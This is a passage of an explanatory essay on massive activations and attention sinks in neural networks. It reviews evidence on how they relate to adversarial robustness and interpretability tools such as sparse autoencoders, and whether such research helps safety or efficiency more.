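An adversarial attack makes a small, carefully chosen change to an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) that massive activations make such attacks harder.

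Their argument concerns where neurons switch on or off. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w · x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the point (1, −0.5) is 0.2 from the boundary, while (100, −0.5) is 59.6 away. One very large coordinate can therefore keep small changes to the input from switching the neuron.

The team trained a simple feed-forward network, a ResNet18 image network, two vision transformers and a small GPT, and examined public checkpoints of Pythia language models. At each stage of training they recorded the three largest activations, accuracy under attack, and local complexity, which counts how many neuron boundaries pass through a small region around an input. For the language models, the attacks changed token embeddings rather than the words. As the largest activations grew, local complexity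 fell and the models became more robust.

Many things change during training, so the team also set the largest activations to zero in three trained models. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
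| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The random controls show that the largest activations matter, but not that they matter specifically for robustness, because setting them to zero also damages ordinary predictions, and a damaged model may be easier to disturb for other reasons. The theory doesn't cover attention or normalization, and it assumes that every neuron gives enough weight to the large coordinate. The large values in the GPT and Pythia models also occur on every token, so they are closer to outlier dimensions than to the massive activations in Llama 2.

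The practical benefit for language models is also unclear. Pythia-160M changed over 93% of its predictions under attack even with its large activations intact, and an attacker who can only enter text cannot make arbitrary changes to embeddings. A better test would be to attack models trained with and without attention gates, which shrink massive activations without breaking the model. If the gated models were easier to fool, it would mean that a popular stability fix makes models less safe.

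Other researchers study attention sinks to make models more reliable. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 200 papers, describes methods that reduce hallucinations in image-and-text models by moving attention from sinks to informative parts of the image. Some papers show that attackers can exploit sinks, which gives defenders a reason to understand them.

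### Are models without sinks easier to interpret?

If sinks and outliers distort interpretability tools, models without them might be easier to study. No one appears to have tested this directly for attention gates or outlier-free optimizers, for example by comparing SAEs trained on two language models that differ only in the gate or optimizer.

The closest evidence for learned sinks comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, so that people could trace the models' computations. They report that adding a learned sink to each attention head led to "cleaner attention circuits" with little effect on the loss, but they don't quantify the improvement.

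One of their examples shows how a sink can make a computation easier to follow. To close a nested list correctly, the model must track how deeply the brackets are nested. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head compares the result with its learned sink, which acts as an explicit threshold. In a flat list, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the later head does nothing, but in a nested list the other tokens outweigh the sink and the head signals that two brackets need closing. The researchers correctly predicted from this explanation that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes.

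Delisle and Tan compared the vision transformer DINOv2 with a version trained with registers, blank tokens that take over the role of sinks. Registers cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 96% to 4%, so the SAE's overall score was no longer misleading. But with registers, the SAE missed 44% of the variance outside that direction, compared with 34% without them. The test used only 512 training images, but it suggests that removing outliers can make a score less misleading without making the model easier to break into features.

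Gates might make some analysis harder. An ordinary attention head copies information through one fixed operation that researchers can study, but a separate gate for each coordinate makes that operation change from token to token.

Optimizers that avoid outliers involve a different trade-off. De Varda and colleagues found that individual coordinates matched linguistic features, and human brain responses to language, slightly better than randomly rotated ones did. If training removes everything that distinguishes coordinates from other directions, tools that study single coordinates may lose this information. SAEs and other tools that look for directions would probably be less affected.

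### How evenly the benefits are shared

One view is that this research helps safety and capabilities about equally because both depend on the same facts. Researchers who know that massive activations are nearly constant can use that fact to repair an SAE or to improve benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues did the latter by masking part of the sink's input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists better training and inference as goals alongside monitoring, so some benefit to capabilities is intended.

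The opposing view is that these measurements mostly benefit efficiency engineering. Once a company's software supports 8-bit training, every run that uses it takes less time. A better SAE improves safety only if somebody uses it, finds a problem and acts on the finding. Much of the gain for interpretability also consists of undoing damage that outliers caused.

The balance of published work supports the second view. In the large language model part of their summary table, Su and colleagues label 67 entries as relevant to efficient inference and 4 as relevant to safety and robustness. About 50 have a label for interpreting mechanisms, and an entry can have several labels. These counts do not measure value, and more efficient inference also lets safety teams monitor more of what a model does. Still, the benefits so far seem unequal.

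The next discovery about outliers could help interpretability research more than it helps training. Training teams already find many of their own fixes, so an outside paper may add little. Interpretability researchers have been slower to apply such findings. The warning about cosine similarity dates from 2021, but Delisle and Tan did not show how badly the same kind of distortion affects the standard scores for SAEs until November 2026.
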